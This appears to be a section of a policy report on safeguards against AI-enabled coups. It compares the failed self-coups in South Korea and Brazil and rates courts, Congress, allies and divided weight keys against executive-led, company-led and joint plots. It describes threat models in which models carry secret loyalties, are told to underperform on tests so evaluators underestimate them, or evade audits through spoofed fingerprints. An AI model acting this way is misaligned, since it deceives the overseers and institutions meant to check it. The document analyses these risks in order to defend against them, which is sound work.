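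False alarms would be a serious problem even if the AI systems had good judgement. Suppose they handled 10 million government tasks a day and wrongly suspected a plot in one out of every million. They would send ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and there might never be a real plot. Whoever received the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring two companies' models to agree would remove many errors, though models with similar training may misread evidence in the same way. An enemy could also invent a plot to provoke an alarm and paralyse the government during a crisis.

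The people a model's reports were meant to expose would also control the model. A company's head could train the reporting behaviour out of it, and a president could demand a version without that behaviour, much as the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refused.

Outsiders could make this harder by occasionally sending the model staged evidence of a plot and checking that an alert arrived. If the alerts stopped, the project would have to explain why. A careful plotter might train the model to report the staged plots and ignore the real one, so the outsiders would also need to inspect how the project had trained it. An inspector general, a congressional audit agency or allied staff could run these tests and inspections if the project had not already shut them out.

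## Attempted seizures of power in South Korea and Brazil

Anthropic's lawsuits and the model controls of June 2026 tested American institutions only in ordinary disputes. South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022 are closer to a seizure of power, because in each country an elected president tried to take or keep power illegally and failed. Both countries had working courts and legislatures and a much stronger ally, the United States, so they offer some evidence about how much domestic institutions and the ally each contributed to stopping the attempt.

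### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced a hostile majority in the National Assembly that was trying to cut his budget and impeach his officials. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, found that he and a few military commanders had begun planning martial law as early as March 2024. Yoon had put alumni of his high school into key posts in the army, police and intelligence services. From July, opposition lawmakers publicly asked whether these appointments were preparation for martial law.

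President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. The times of the National Assembly's vote to lift it and of Yoon's reversal come from *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

| Local time | Time since the declaration | Event |
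|---|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | 0 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 11:00 pm | about 30 minutes | A military order banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, takes effect |
| about 11:50 pm | 1 hour 20 minutes | Helicopters carrying special forces reach the Assembly |
| just after 1:00 am | about 2½ hours | The Assembly votes 190–0 to end martial law |
| about 4:30 am | about 6 hours | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

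Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly asks for it. The outcome depended on whether 151 lawmakers could get into the chamber before soldiers emptied it. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to the building and called on citizens to defend it. Crowds came and blocked the soldiers from the main hall. Eighteen of the 190 lawmakers who voted belonged to Yoon's party, but the other 172 would have been enough.

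The soldiers were also slow. An officer at the command that controls Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. A colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The head of the special forces, General Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out before they had a quorum. Kwak did not do so, and Yoon has denied giving the order.

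This was far from a mutiny. As GIGA points out, significant parts of the force obeyed, and soldiers took over the election commission's offices without much trouble. Special forces could also have pushed through the crowd at the Assembly if they had been willing to hurt people. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes their reluctance partly to the memory of May 1980, when soldiers killed civilians protesting against martial law in Gwangju.

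### What the United States knew and did

The United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea, but Yoon reportedly did not tell the US National Security Council before he declared martial law. American officials said during the night that they hoped for a peaceful solution under the rule of law. The sharpest public criticism came after martial law had ended, when Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that Yoon had "badly misjudged" the situation.

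Washington had no formal power to intervene. An American general would command most South Korean forces in a war, but Seoul has controlled them in peacetime since 1994. The Americans had more authority in 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan was seizing power. The South Korean army wanted to send a division from the joint command to Gwangju, and the American commander agreed to release it. American authority did not stop Chun, partly because it did not cover the special forces he relied on most, who had done most of the killing in Gwangju.

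The Americans had a strong interest in what Yoon was planning. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) describes his conviction for sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had retaliated, American troops could have been drawn into a war. North Korea complained publicly about the drones at the time, but the purpose of the flights was secret. Allied inspectors at an AI project could similarly see an unusual training run without learning what it was for.

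### Removing and prosecuting Yoon

Martial law ended after six hours, but it took four months to remove Yoon from office. Most of his party walked out of the first impeachment vote on 7 December, which left too few members for the vote to be valid. A second vote on 14 December succeeded. The Constitutional Court, which had to confirm the impeachment, had three empty seats, and the acting president refused to fill them. The Assembly impeached him as well. His replacement appointed two of the three judges, and on 4 April 2025 the court voted unanimously to remove Yoon.

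Meanwhile Yoon stayed in his residence behind hundreds of presidential guards. They turned investigators away on 3 January, and investigators needed a second, much larger operation on 15 January to detain him. A small force loyal to one person can evidently delay enforcement of a court's warrant for some time, even when that person's powers are suspended.

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offenses that included using his guards to resist arrest and bypassing his cabinet (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Some ministers learned of the decree only when Yoon announced it to them, and he did not summon others.

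### Brazil's commanders refuse

Jair Bolsonaro spent much of his presidency claiming, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were open to fraud. On 30 October 2022 he lost the presidential run-off to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. According to the federal police, Bolsonaro and his advisers then drafted a decree that would have used emergency powers against the electoral court and overturned the result. He presented the plan to the heads of the armed forces in a series of meetings.

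Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, the head of the air force, testified that Admiral Almir Garnier, the head of the navy, offered Bolsonaro his troops. Baptista and General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, the head of the army, refused to take part. Baptista testified that Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes recalls a milder warning, that the president could face legal consequences. Baptista also told the police that the attempt would probably have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed to it.

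The plotters tried to change the two men's minds. Walter Braga Netto, a retired general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, urged allies to attack the commanders and their families on social media. Police say some officers also planned to murder Lula, the vice president-elect and a Supreme Court judge, and called off one operation in mid-December when their men were already in place. Bolsonaro, who denies plotting a coup, flew to Florida two days before Lula took office. On 8 January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping the army would step in. It did not, and the police cleared the buildings by that evening.

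In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He is serving the sentence under house arrest and may not serve all of it. In May 2026 Congress enacted a law that changes how judges calculate sentences for coup offences. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026) reports that a majority of the court voted on 6 December to uphold it. *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law* (Mann, 2026) reports that the law does not reduce any sentence automatically. But a future plotter in Brazil can now expect a lighter punishment than Bolsonaro originally received.

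### American pressure on Brazil's officers

The United States was much more active in Brazil than in South Korea, because Bolsonaro had been attacking the election in public for over a year. In July 2021 CIA director William Burns visited Brasília and reportedly told senior officials that Bolsonaro should stop casting doubt on the voting system. Defence secretary Lloyd Austin visited in July 2022 and spoke publicly about the need for civilian control of the armed forces. The Financial Times later reported that American officials had privately told Brazilian officers that a coup would badly damage military ties between the two countries. The American general responsible for Latin America repeated the message on visits in September and November. On election night President Biden congratulated Lula almost immediately, which made it harder for Bolsonaro to present the result as doubtful.

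This may have mattered. Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the Supreme Court, said in 2025 that he had asked American diplomats several times for statements supporting Brazil's democracy. He thought the statements had some influence because Brazilian officers depend on the United States for training and equipment and dislike being on bad terms with it.

But Garnier presumably knew the American position as well as his colleagues did, and he was still willing to take part. Freire Gomes and Baptista told the court that they had seen no legal basis for the plan. Witnesses in a coup trial have an obvious motive to present themselves as defenders of the constitution, so the two men may also have been thinking about American equipment. At most, the evidence suggests that Washington made refusal easier for men who were already inclined to refuse. In South Korea, soldiers and lawmakers stopped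 the attempt before any serious foreign pressure began, although officers there could easily have guessed that Washington would disapprove.

American pressure then turned against Brazil's courts. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing among his reasons Bolsonaro's trial, which he called a witch hunt. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway. An ally that defends a country's democracy under one leader may therefore work against its courts under the next, and MacAskill's founding countries could change in the same way. The conviction also shows that even heavy pressure can fail against a determined institution. American allies would have less leverage over Washington than Trump had over Brazil.

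### How often self-coups succeed

Most self-coups succeed, unlike the attempts in South Korea and Brazil. In a December 2024 article for Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who collect data on coups, counted 46 attempted self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded. A third of the attempts took place in the most recent decade.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which keeps the largest register of coups, lists 472 that succeeded and 408 that failed, a success rate of only 54%. A president who stages a self-coup starts with many advantages over ordinary coup plotters, including legal command of the army and officials' habit of obedience. The advantage also seems to last, since *Coup leader survival* finds that leaders who came to power in a coup face a significantly higher risk of removal than those who used illegal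 means to stay in power.

A success rate above 80% leaves at most nine failures among the 46 cases, so any theory about why elected leaders fail rests on very few examples. The rate is presumably high partly because most leaders wait until they expect to win. Some who sound out a general and give up after a refusal will never appear in the data, which would make self-coups look more successful than they are. Bolsonaro's meetings with the commanders, for example, might have stayed secret if nobody had investigated the riot.

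Researchers also disagree on what counts as a self-coup. Chin and Wright include Trump's pressure on officials after the 2020 election as an attempt, but exclude cases in which a president gets the legislature and the courts to extend term limits. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) combines eight older datasets with new research and identifies 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, by autocrats as well as elected leaders. Another 90 incidents met only some of the criteria.

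In Chin and Wright's data, only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt to seize power, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand.

### Whether foreign hostility shortens a usurper's rule

*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) tested whether leaders who take power in a coup fall sooner when other countries react badly. The researchers used a large record of political events to measure foreign and domestic reactions, then compared these with how long each leader lasted. Foreign reactions had a strong effect, especially those from powerful countries. There was weaker evidence that reactions from individual governments mattered most during the Cold War and those from international organisations mattered most afterwards.

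That supports allied pressure in general more than it supports pressure on an American president. The effect is strongest when the objecting country is powerful, and Britain or the Netherlands would be objecting to a country far more powerful than itself. The study also covers ordinary coups, after which foreign governments can demand the return of the ousted leader. The Council on Foreign Relations advises that reversing a coup usually takes quick action and depends on how much support and control that leader still has. In a self-coup, the plotter is the recognised leader, so there may be nobody obvious to restore. Governments may also condemn most loudly the regimes that already look weak, which would make condemnation seem more effective than it is.

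Condemnation could even make things worse. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that foreign reactions help determine whether coup leaders move towards democracy or authoritarian rule, and that leaders who meet hostility tend towards authoritarian rule. Continuing to send aid is not clearly better. Goldsmith's preliminary analysis suggests that the more economic aid a country receives after a self-coup, the less likely it is to hold competitive elections. That finding has little direct bearing on the United States, which does not depend on aid, but allies who kept buying American AI and chips after a seizure of power would be supporting the new rulers in a similar way.

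Foreign disapproval may also have less effect than it used to. Powell (2024), in *The return of military regimes*, notes that African officers who seized power used to hand it over to a civilian quickly, at least for show. None of those who had seized power since 2021 had handed it to a civilian by November 2024. Chin and Wright suspect that self-coups have become more common partly because democracies now punish them less.

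### Courts compared with legislatures

South Korea's lawmakers acted within hours and its judges took months, but courts appear to matter more over a longer period. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identifies 96 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy became markedly less democratic. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 (23%) stopped before democracy broke down.

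The study uses two statistical models to examine what distinguishes the countries that survived. One covers which democracies avoid such a decline, and the other covers which ones recover once it has begun. Both include separate measures of how far courts and legislatures restrain the executive, along with income, past experience of democracy and several other factors. Stronger judicial restraint was associated with better survival at both stages. Legislative restraint had no detectable effect at either stage, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

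The study makes no firm causal claim, and its measure of courts may partly record an early sign of decline rather than a cause. That measure combines judges' independence with whether the executive obeys their rulings and respects the constitution, so the score will be low once a leader has started to ignore judges, when the decline is already under way. Using the previous year's scores reduces this problem but does not remove it.

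The attacks also differ in speed. The declines in the study lasted 4.7 years on average, long enough for people to bring lawsuits and for judges to rule on them. Yoon needed to win in a single night, so a court that takes weeks would have been too late. Courts may therefore be the better defence against a president who slowly replaces officials with obedient AI, while a legislature that can meet at midnight may be better against sudden martial law. Neither Yoon nor Bolsonaro had captured the legislature or the courts. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) finds that the decisive moments come when the executive captures one of these bodies, particularly when a legislative supermajority or full control of the judiciary allows it to change the constitution.

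### What would change with AI

When self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites desert the leader, according to Chin and Wright. Advanced AI could let a president manage without many of those people. In Seoul, an air traffic officer who wanted an explanation delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. A robot unit trained to obey the president would not have waited for him, and an AI system that controlled the airspace might have cleared the helicopters at once. The crowd outside the Assembly was effective because the soldiers were unwilling to kill fellow citizens, but obedient robots might have pushed through it.

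Brazil's plot needed the agreement of even fewer people, and the army commander, Freire Gomes, was probably the decisive one. Bolsonaro could have dismissed him, but a new commander would still have had to persuade the generals under his command. With an automated force, a president would need at most one compliant commander.

Good luck also played a part. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compares democracies that survived an elected leader's attacks with others that did not. In those that survived, the leader had made serious mistakes, including major policy blunders. Yoon moved before his soldiers were ready and left the internet running while his main opponent broadcast a call for help. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. A capable AI adviser would probably have pointed out both errors.

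A legal rule that the United States lacks helped protect South Korea. A simple majority of the Assembly could end martial law without Yoon's consent, whereas a US president can veto a resolution to end a national emergency. Trump did so in 2019 after both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override him. Rozenshtein's proposal that emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days would help, but it would be too slow to stop an attempt like Yoon's, which lasted one night.

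For allies, Brazil is the more encouraging case. The Americans tried to persuade Bolsonaro, but they also spoke to the officers whose help he would need, long before he asked for it. British, Canadian or Japanese officers who work with American ones could do the same. These allies could not threaten to cut off the Pentagon's equipment, but they could say that their governments would not recognise an illegal order or share intelligence with those who carried it out. This would work only while American officers still had the power to refuse, and only if the allies suspected something early enough. Bolsonaro had announced his intentions for more than a year, whereas the United States apparently learned of Yoon's martial law when everyone else did.

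## How each safeguard fares when the president, a company or both seize power

Yoon had no AI to replace his reluctant soldiers, and nobody is known to have been planning a coup in the American disputes of 2026. This section therefore compares the safeguards by following a hypothetical executive-led, company-led and joint AI-enabled coup through the same four steps. The group prepares in secret, gains sole use of the best AI, disables the people who could stop it, and takes open control. Real plotters may not plan so neatly. Davidson and colleagues think it most plausible that they would start out wanting much less power than that.

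### Preparing in secret

A president who wants AI models to put presidential directives first needs many people's help. Officials have to write the requirement, and a company has to train its models to follow it. Any of these people could alert Congress, and the company could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Under MacAskill's treaty, four founding countries could also reject the change to the model spec.

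A company-led plot needs fewer people, since AI systems doing the company's research could train a secret loyalty into its models without human help. Davidson and colleagues add that the chief executive could tell the models to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate them. Whistleblowers and outside auditors have the best chance of noticing the plot, but only while the company still employs people who see the training or lets auditors examine it.

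If the president and a company plot together, some of the reporting channels lead back to the plotters. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin 2026) reports that in October the president's AI task force told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, to set up incident reporting. His system may work well for accidents, but an engineer who suspected the president of plotting would have to report to someone else.

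### Gaining sole access

The controls of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, which shows how fast a president can restrict a model. A president who wanted sole access would have to keep the models from American customers too. British testers would notice that new models had stopped arriving. If the project had encrypted its weights under a six-of-nine lock, the president would also need five foreign governments to help unlock a new model.

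A company can gain sole access to its best models just by not releasing them. Davidson and colleagues note that complex antitrust cases often take years, that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company has not behaved anti-competitively, and that a chief executive could hide the company's growth in subsidiaries. The government's faster tools include export controls and perhaps the Defense Production Act. A president could also misuse these tools, but a law that took them away from the president would make a company harder to stop.

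If the president and a company seized power together, the president could restrict every other company. The partner company would have no reason to sue, but its rivals would, and they would probably have standing for the same reason Anthropic did. Merging all the companies into one project beforehand would remove these plaintiffs.

### Disabling opponents

A small group can seize power if the rest of the army does not intervene. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could keep other forces from intervening. If one project's AI designed most military systems, many of them might share the same flaws. A group with superior hacking tools could then disable some and use the rest. Officers who relied on the same AI adviser might all hear from it at once that the coup had already succeeded.

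Buying AI from several suppliers helps against a seizure of power by either the president or a company, provided the suppliers' systems really differ. But a company far ahead of its rivals might be able to break into their training and make their models loyal to itself.

At this stage, a president would also replace commanders, dismiss inspectors general and arrest keyholders. Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders to military AI should pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Replacing one general would then not be enough, but these requirements have to be built into the AI before the president wants to break them.

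### Taking open control

Audits and whistleblower laws can help only before the seizure becomes public. Congress might meet as quickly as South Korea's Assembly did, but a president could veto its resolution. A judge could declare the orders illegal the same day, but the ruling would help only if the people or machines receiving the orders followed it.

Divided keys cannot stop a model that is already running, and even chips that need a new licence every week could keep working throughout a seizure as quick as Yoon's attempt. Allies could destroy chips they own, stop supplying equipment and refuse to recognise the new rulers. Most of these measures would do their damage over months, and a group that had already automated the army might survive them.

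### The safeguards side by side

The table assumes that the United States has adopted a reasonably strong form of each safeguard and that AI has replaced some, but not most, soldiers and officials. It includes federal agencies because they are the main check on a company.

| Safeguard | Executive-led seizure | Company-led seizure | Joint seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Weak: the president directs them, though officials may refuse | Strong if they notice in time: they have police, soldiers and emergency powers | Weak: one of the plotters directs them |
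| Courts | Moderate early, weak later: they need the executive to enforce orders | Strong with evidence: the government can sue and enforce the ruling | Weak: the partner company will not sue, though a rival might |
| Congress | Moderate: it can investigate and withhold money, but removal takes two thirds of the Senate | Moderate: it can question the company, and agencies can act on the answers | Weak to moderate: both plotters hide evidence, but rivals can testify |
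| Several AI suppliers | Weak if any supplier will do, stronger if all must agree | Fairly strong while rivals are equally capable | Weak: the president can favour the partner |
| Divided weight keys | Moderate before the model runs, weak afterwards | Moderate: the company may have kept another copy | Weak to moderate: the partner can train a replacement |
| Whistleblower protection | Moderate early: many people see the preparations | Moderate until AI does the research | Weak: secrecy rules cover the work and fewer people see it |
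| Allied oversight | Moderate early through votes and keys, weak later inside the country | Weak to moderate: useful for detection, but US agencies can act faster | Moderate early: neither plotter employs the allies, but they have little force |

### Where the cases disagree with these judgements

The June controls support the view that the executive is the strongest check on a company, and nonplus agrees, rating company-only routes less likely than those involving a head of government. But Anthropic obeyed the directive, so this does not show how the government would stop a company that resisted. Cotra warns that a military using AI loyal to the company that built it would be like a government run by foreign double agents.

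The government might also notice too late. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator in the middle of the year. Nothing suggests a plot, but OpenAI took months to confirm the access publicly. Davidson and colleagues also mention a company that outgrows the rest of the economy and legally buys control of most resources, which would give the police no crime to investigate.

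Allies may therefore help more against a company than their lack of force suggests. If American agencies used a company's own AI to help audit its model, British testers using a different AI might find what the Americans missed. State governments could help in a similar way. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Such a lawsuit is much less than would be needed to stop a coup, but it lets state attorneys general demand documents, and the president cannot fire them.

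Checks inside the executive branch are generally expected to weaken together when a president tries to seize power. Trump's removal of inspectors general fits this expectation. Stead and Hobbs call the Anthropic dispute "a warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The Pentagon's conduct supports that description, but the government did obey Judge Lin's injunction.

Some of the most important refusals came from people inside the chain of command. Brazil's army commander would not join the plot, South Korean officers delayed the helicopters and reinforcements, and Atkinson, whom Trump had appointed, told Congress that the Ukraine complaint existed. American pressure in Brazil, if it mattered, worked through officers whom Bolsonaro commanded. Allies may depend on such people as much as courts do. If so, the AI systems that Rozenshtein expects to free presidents from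 human limits would weaken allied influence too.

None of the cases involves a president and a company plotting together, so the judgements on joint seizures rest on reasoning alone. In a joint plot, the two lose most of their reason to restrain each other, but probably not all of it. The president would have reason to fear that the models secretly favour the company, as they do in the Apex AI scenario. A cautious president would bring in auditors, who might reveal the plot. The chief executive would have reason to distrust the president too, and so to keep a copy of the weights away from the government. This mutual distrust could slow the plot and leave more witnesses.

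### When one order disables several checks

If three checks each fail 30% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they fail only when a single event disables all three, they fail together 30% of the time, and the second and third checks add no protection.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose there is some chance that a single presidential order disables every domestic check, that the checks otherwise fail independently, and that each still fails 30% of the time overall. The table compares three domestic checks alone, three plus a fourth of the same quality, and three plus an ally that fails 70% of the time, independently of the order.

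| Chance that one order disables every domestic check | Three domestic checks all fail | All fail, with a fourth domestic check | All fail, with a weak but independent ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 14.1% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 21.0% |

In the 10% row, each check fails 22.2% of the time when there is no such order, which makes its overall failure rate 10% + 90% × 22.2% = 30%. The chance that all three fail is 10% + 90% × (22.2%)³, or about 11%.

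These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why an unreliable check can be worth adding. If the order has even a 5% chance of disabling every domestic check, an ally that fails 70% of the time helps more than another domestic check that fails 30% of the time.

Some events could weaken several safeguards at once. Classifying a project would hide it from most judges and members of Congress and make it dangerous for staff to speak about it. A compliant Justice Department could decline to prosecute contempt of Congress and fail to enforce court orders. A war scare could make every institution more willing to defer to the president, as South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol apparently hoped when he sent drones over Pyongyang.

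### Whether the same order reaches the allies

The calculation assumes that a president's order does not affect the ally. This is doubtful because Washington twice cut British testers off from new models in 2026. If the order disables the ally too, the figure in the 10% row rises from 7.7% to 10.7%, barely better than the 11.0% without an ally.

How well an allied safeguard holds up against a president depends on where the allies exercise their power. A president can easily withdraw testing access or send seconded engineers home, but has no such authority over a share of a key in Tokyo or a lithography factory in the Netherlands, and would have to use threats instead. Threats can work, as when Britain gave up its atomic veto in 1948 although it still had uranium to withhold. A president could also threaten every ally at once, since all eight of the other founding countries in MacAskill's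 proposal trade with the United States and most depend on it for defence.

A plan written for Forethought calls for a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, so they can bargain better and act as a stronger check. Promising to respond together would also make them harder to threaten one by one.

A company-led seizure might depend on a compromised model instead of an order. If British, Canadian and Japanese ministries used the same company's AI as Washington, a secret loyalty in that AI could mislead all of them. Allies would be more independent if some of them used AI from other developers.

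### Combining safeguards

Congress could pass a statute that guarantees access for allied testers and seconded staff, and forbids the president to cut them off through export controls without telling Congress why. Davidson and colleagues give the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. A statute would remedy one of that agreement's main faults, its secrecy from Congress.

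The law would need to say who can sue, or a court might find that nobody has standing. A president could veto it, but once it was in force, a later president would need Congress to repeal it. Enforcement would still depend on the executive, though officials would find it harder to call an obvious violation a policy change.

A lock could require approval from both domestic and allied keyholders. If a president has a 20% chance of getting enough keyholders in each group to cooperate, and the groups decide independently, the chance of getting both is 4%. The true figure would be higher, because an invented emergency that convinced one group would probably help to convince the other. The lock would also block some legitimate requests. If each group wrongly refuses 10% of them, again independently, the lock blocks 19%. That may be acceptable for a rare decision, such as changing whom military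 AI obeys, but it would be intolerable for daily operations.

The law could also require the project to send the same reports to Congress and allied governments at the same time. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to tell legislators from all major parties, and where possible allied countries, what their models can do, who uses them and what their model specs say. Reporting to everyone at once would make it harder for one official to hold up a warning, as Maguire did in 2019, and would let recipients compare their versions.

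It would be useful to send a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the weights straight after training. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprint in several safe places, which could include congressional auditors' offices and allied capitals. Any later change to the weights would almost certainly produce a different code, so auditors could recalculate it to check whether someone had altered the model. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the start, and a dishonest data centre could run the calculation on an untouched copy while using an altered one.

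The people receiving these reports would need AI to keep up with them. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best systems. If those systems all came from one company and shared a secret loyalty, they could mislead every branch at once.

### Safeguards that a plotter could remove

Davidson and colleagues expect even removable safeguards to deter opportunists. In their example, a leader considers a coup only after a superintelligent model without safety restrictions identifies this as the best way to achieve the leader's aims and produces a plan that allows plausible deniability. Limiting access to such models could prevent the attempt, even if the leader could remove the limit with enough effort. Bolsonaro's conduct fits this account fairly well, since he explored a coup for weeks, then left for Florida after two of his three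 military commanders refused to support it.

Removing a safeguard can also expose a plot. Davidson and colleagues note that ending transparency or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who might resist, and that it is harder to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. If a president expelled the allied engineers, Congress and the allies would know and could demand an explanation.

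But such actions often have ordinary explanations, as the White House's September request about British testers did. Congress could make the warning more useful by deciding its consequences beforehand. For example, funding for the AI project could stop automatically if allied inspectors lost access for more than a few days.

The opposite danger is that the safeguards give false comfort. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition. Its example is the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who decides to seize power. If the essay is right, legal safeguards will be worth very little once one person has sole control of such a system. That is a strong objection to relying on them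 during the last step of a seizure, but a weaker one earlier, because many of the safeguards are meant to stop anyone from gaining sole control.

False comfort could also lead a government to take more risk. Suppose removable safeguards cut the risk of a coup by 40%, but also lead the government to choose an arrangement that would be twice as risky without them. The risk is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was before. Allied votes could have this effect if they made a single AGI project seem safe enough to replace several competing companies.
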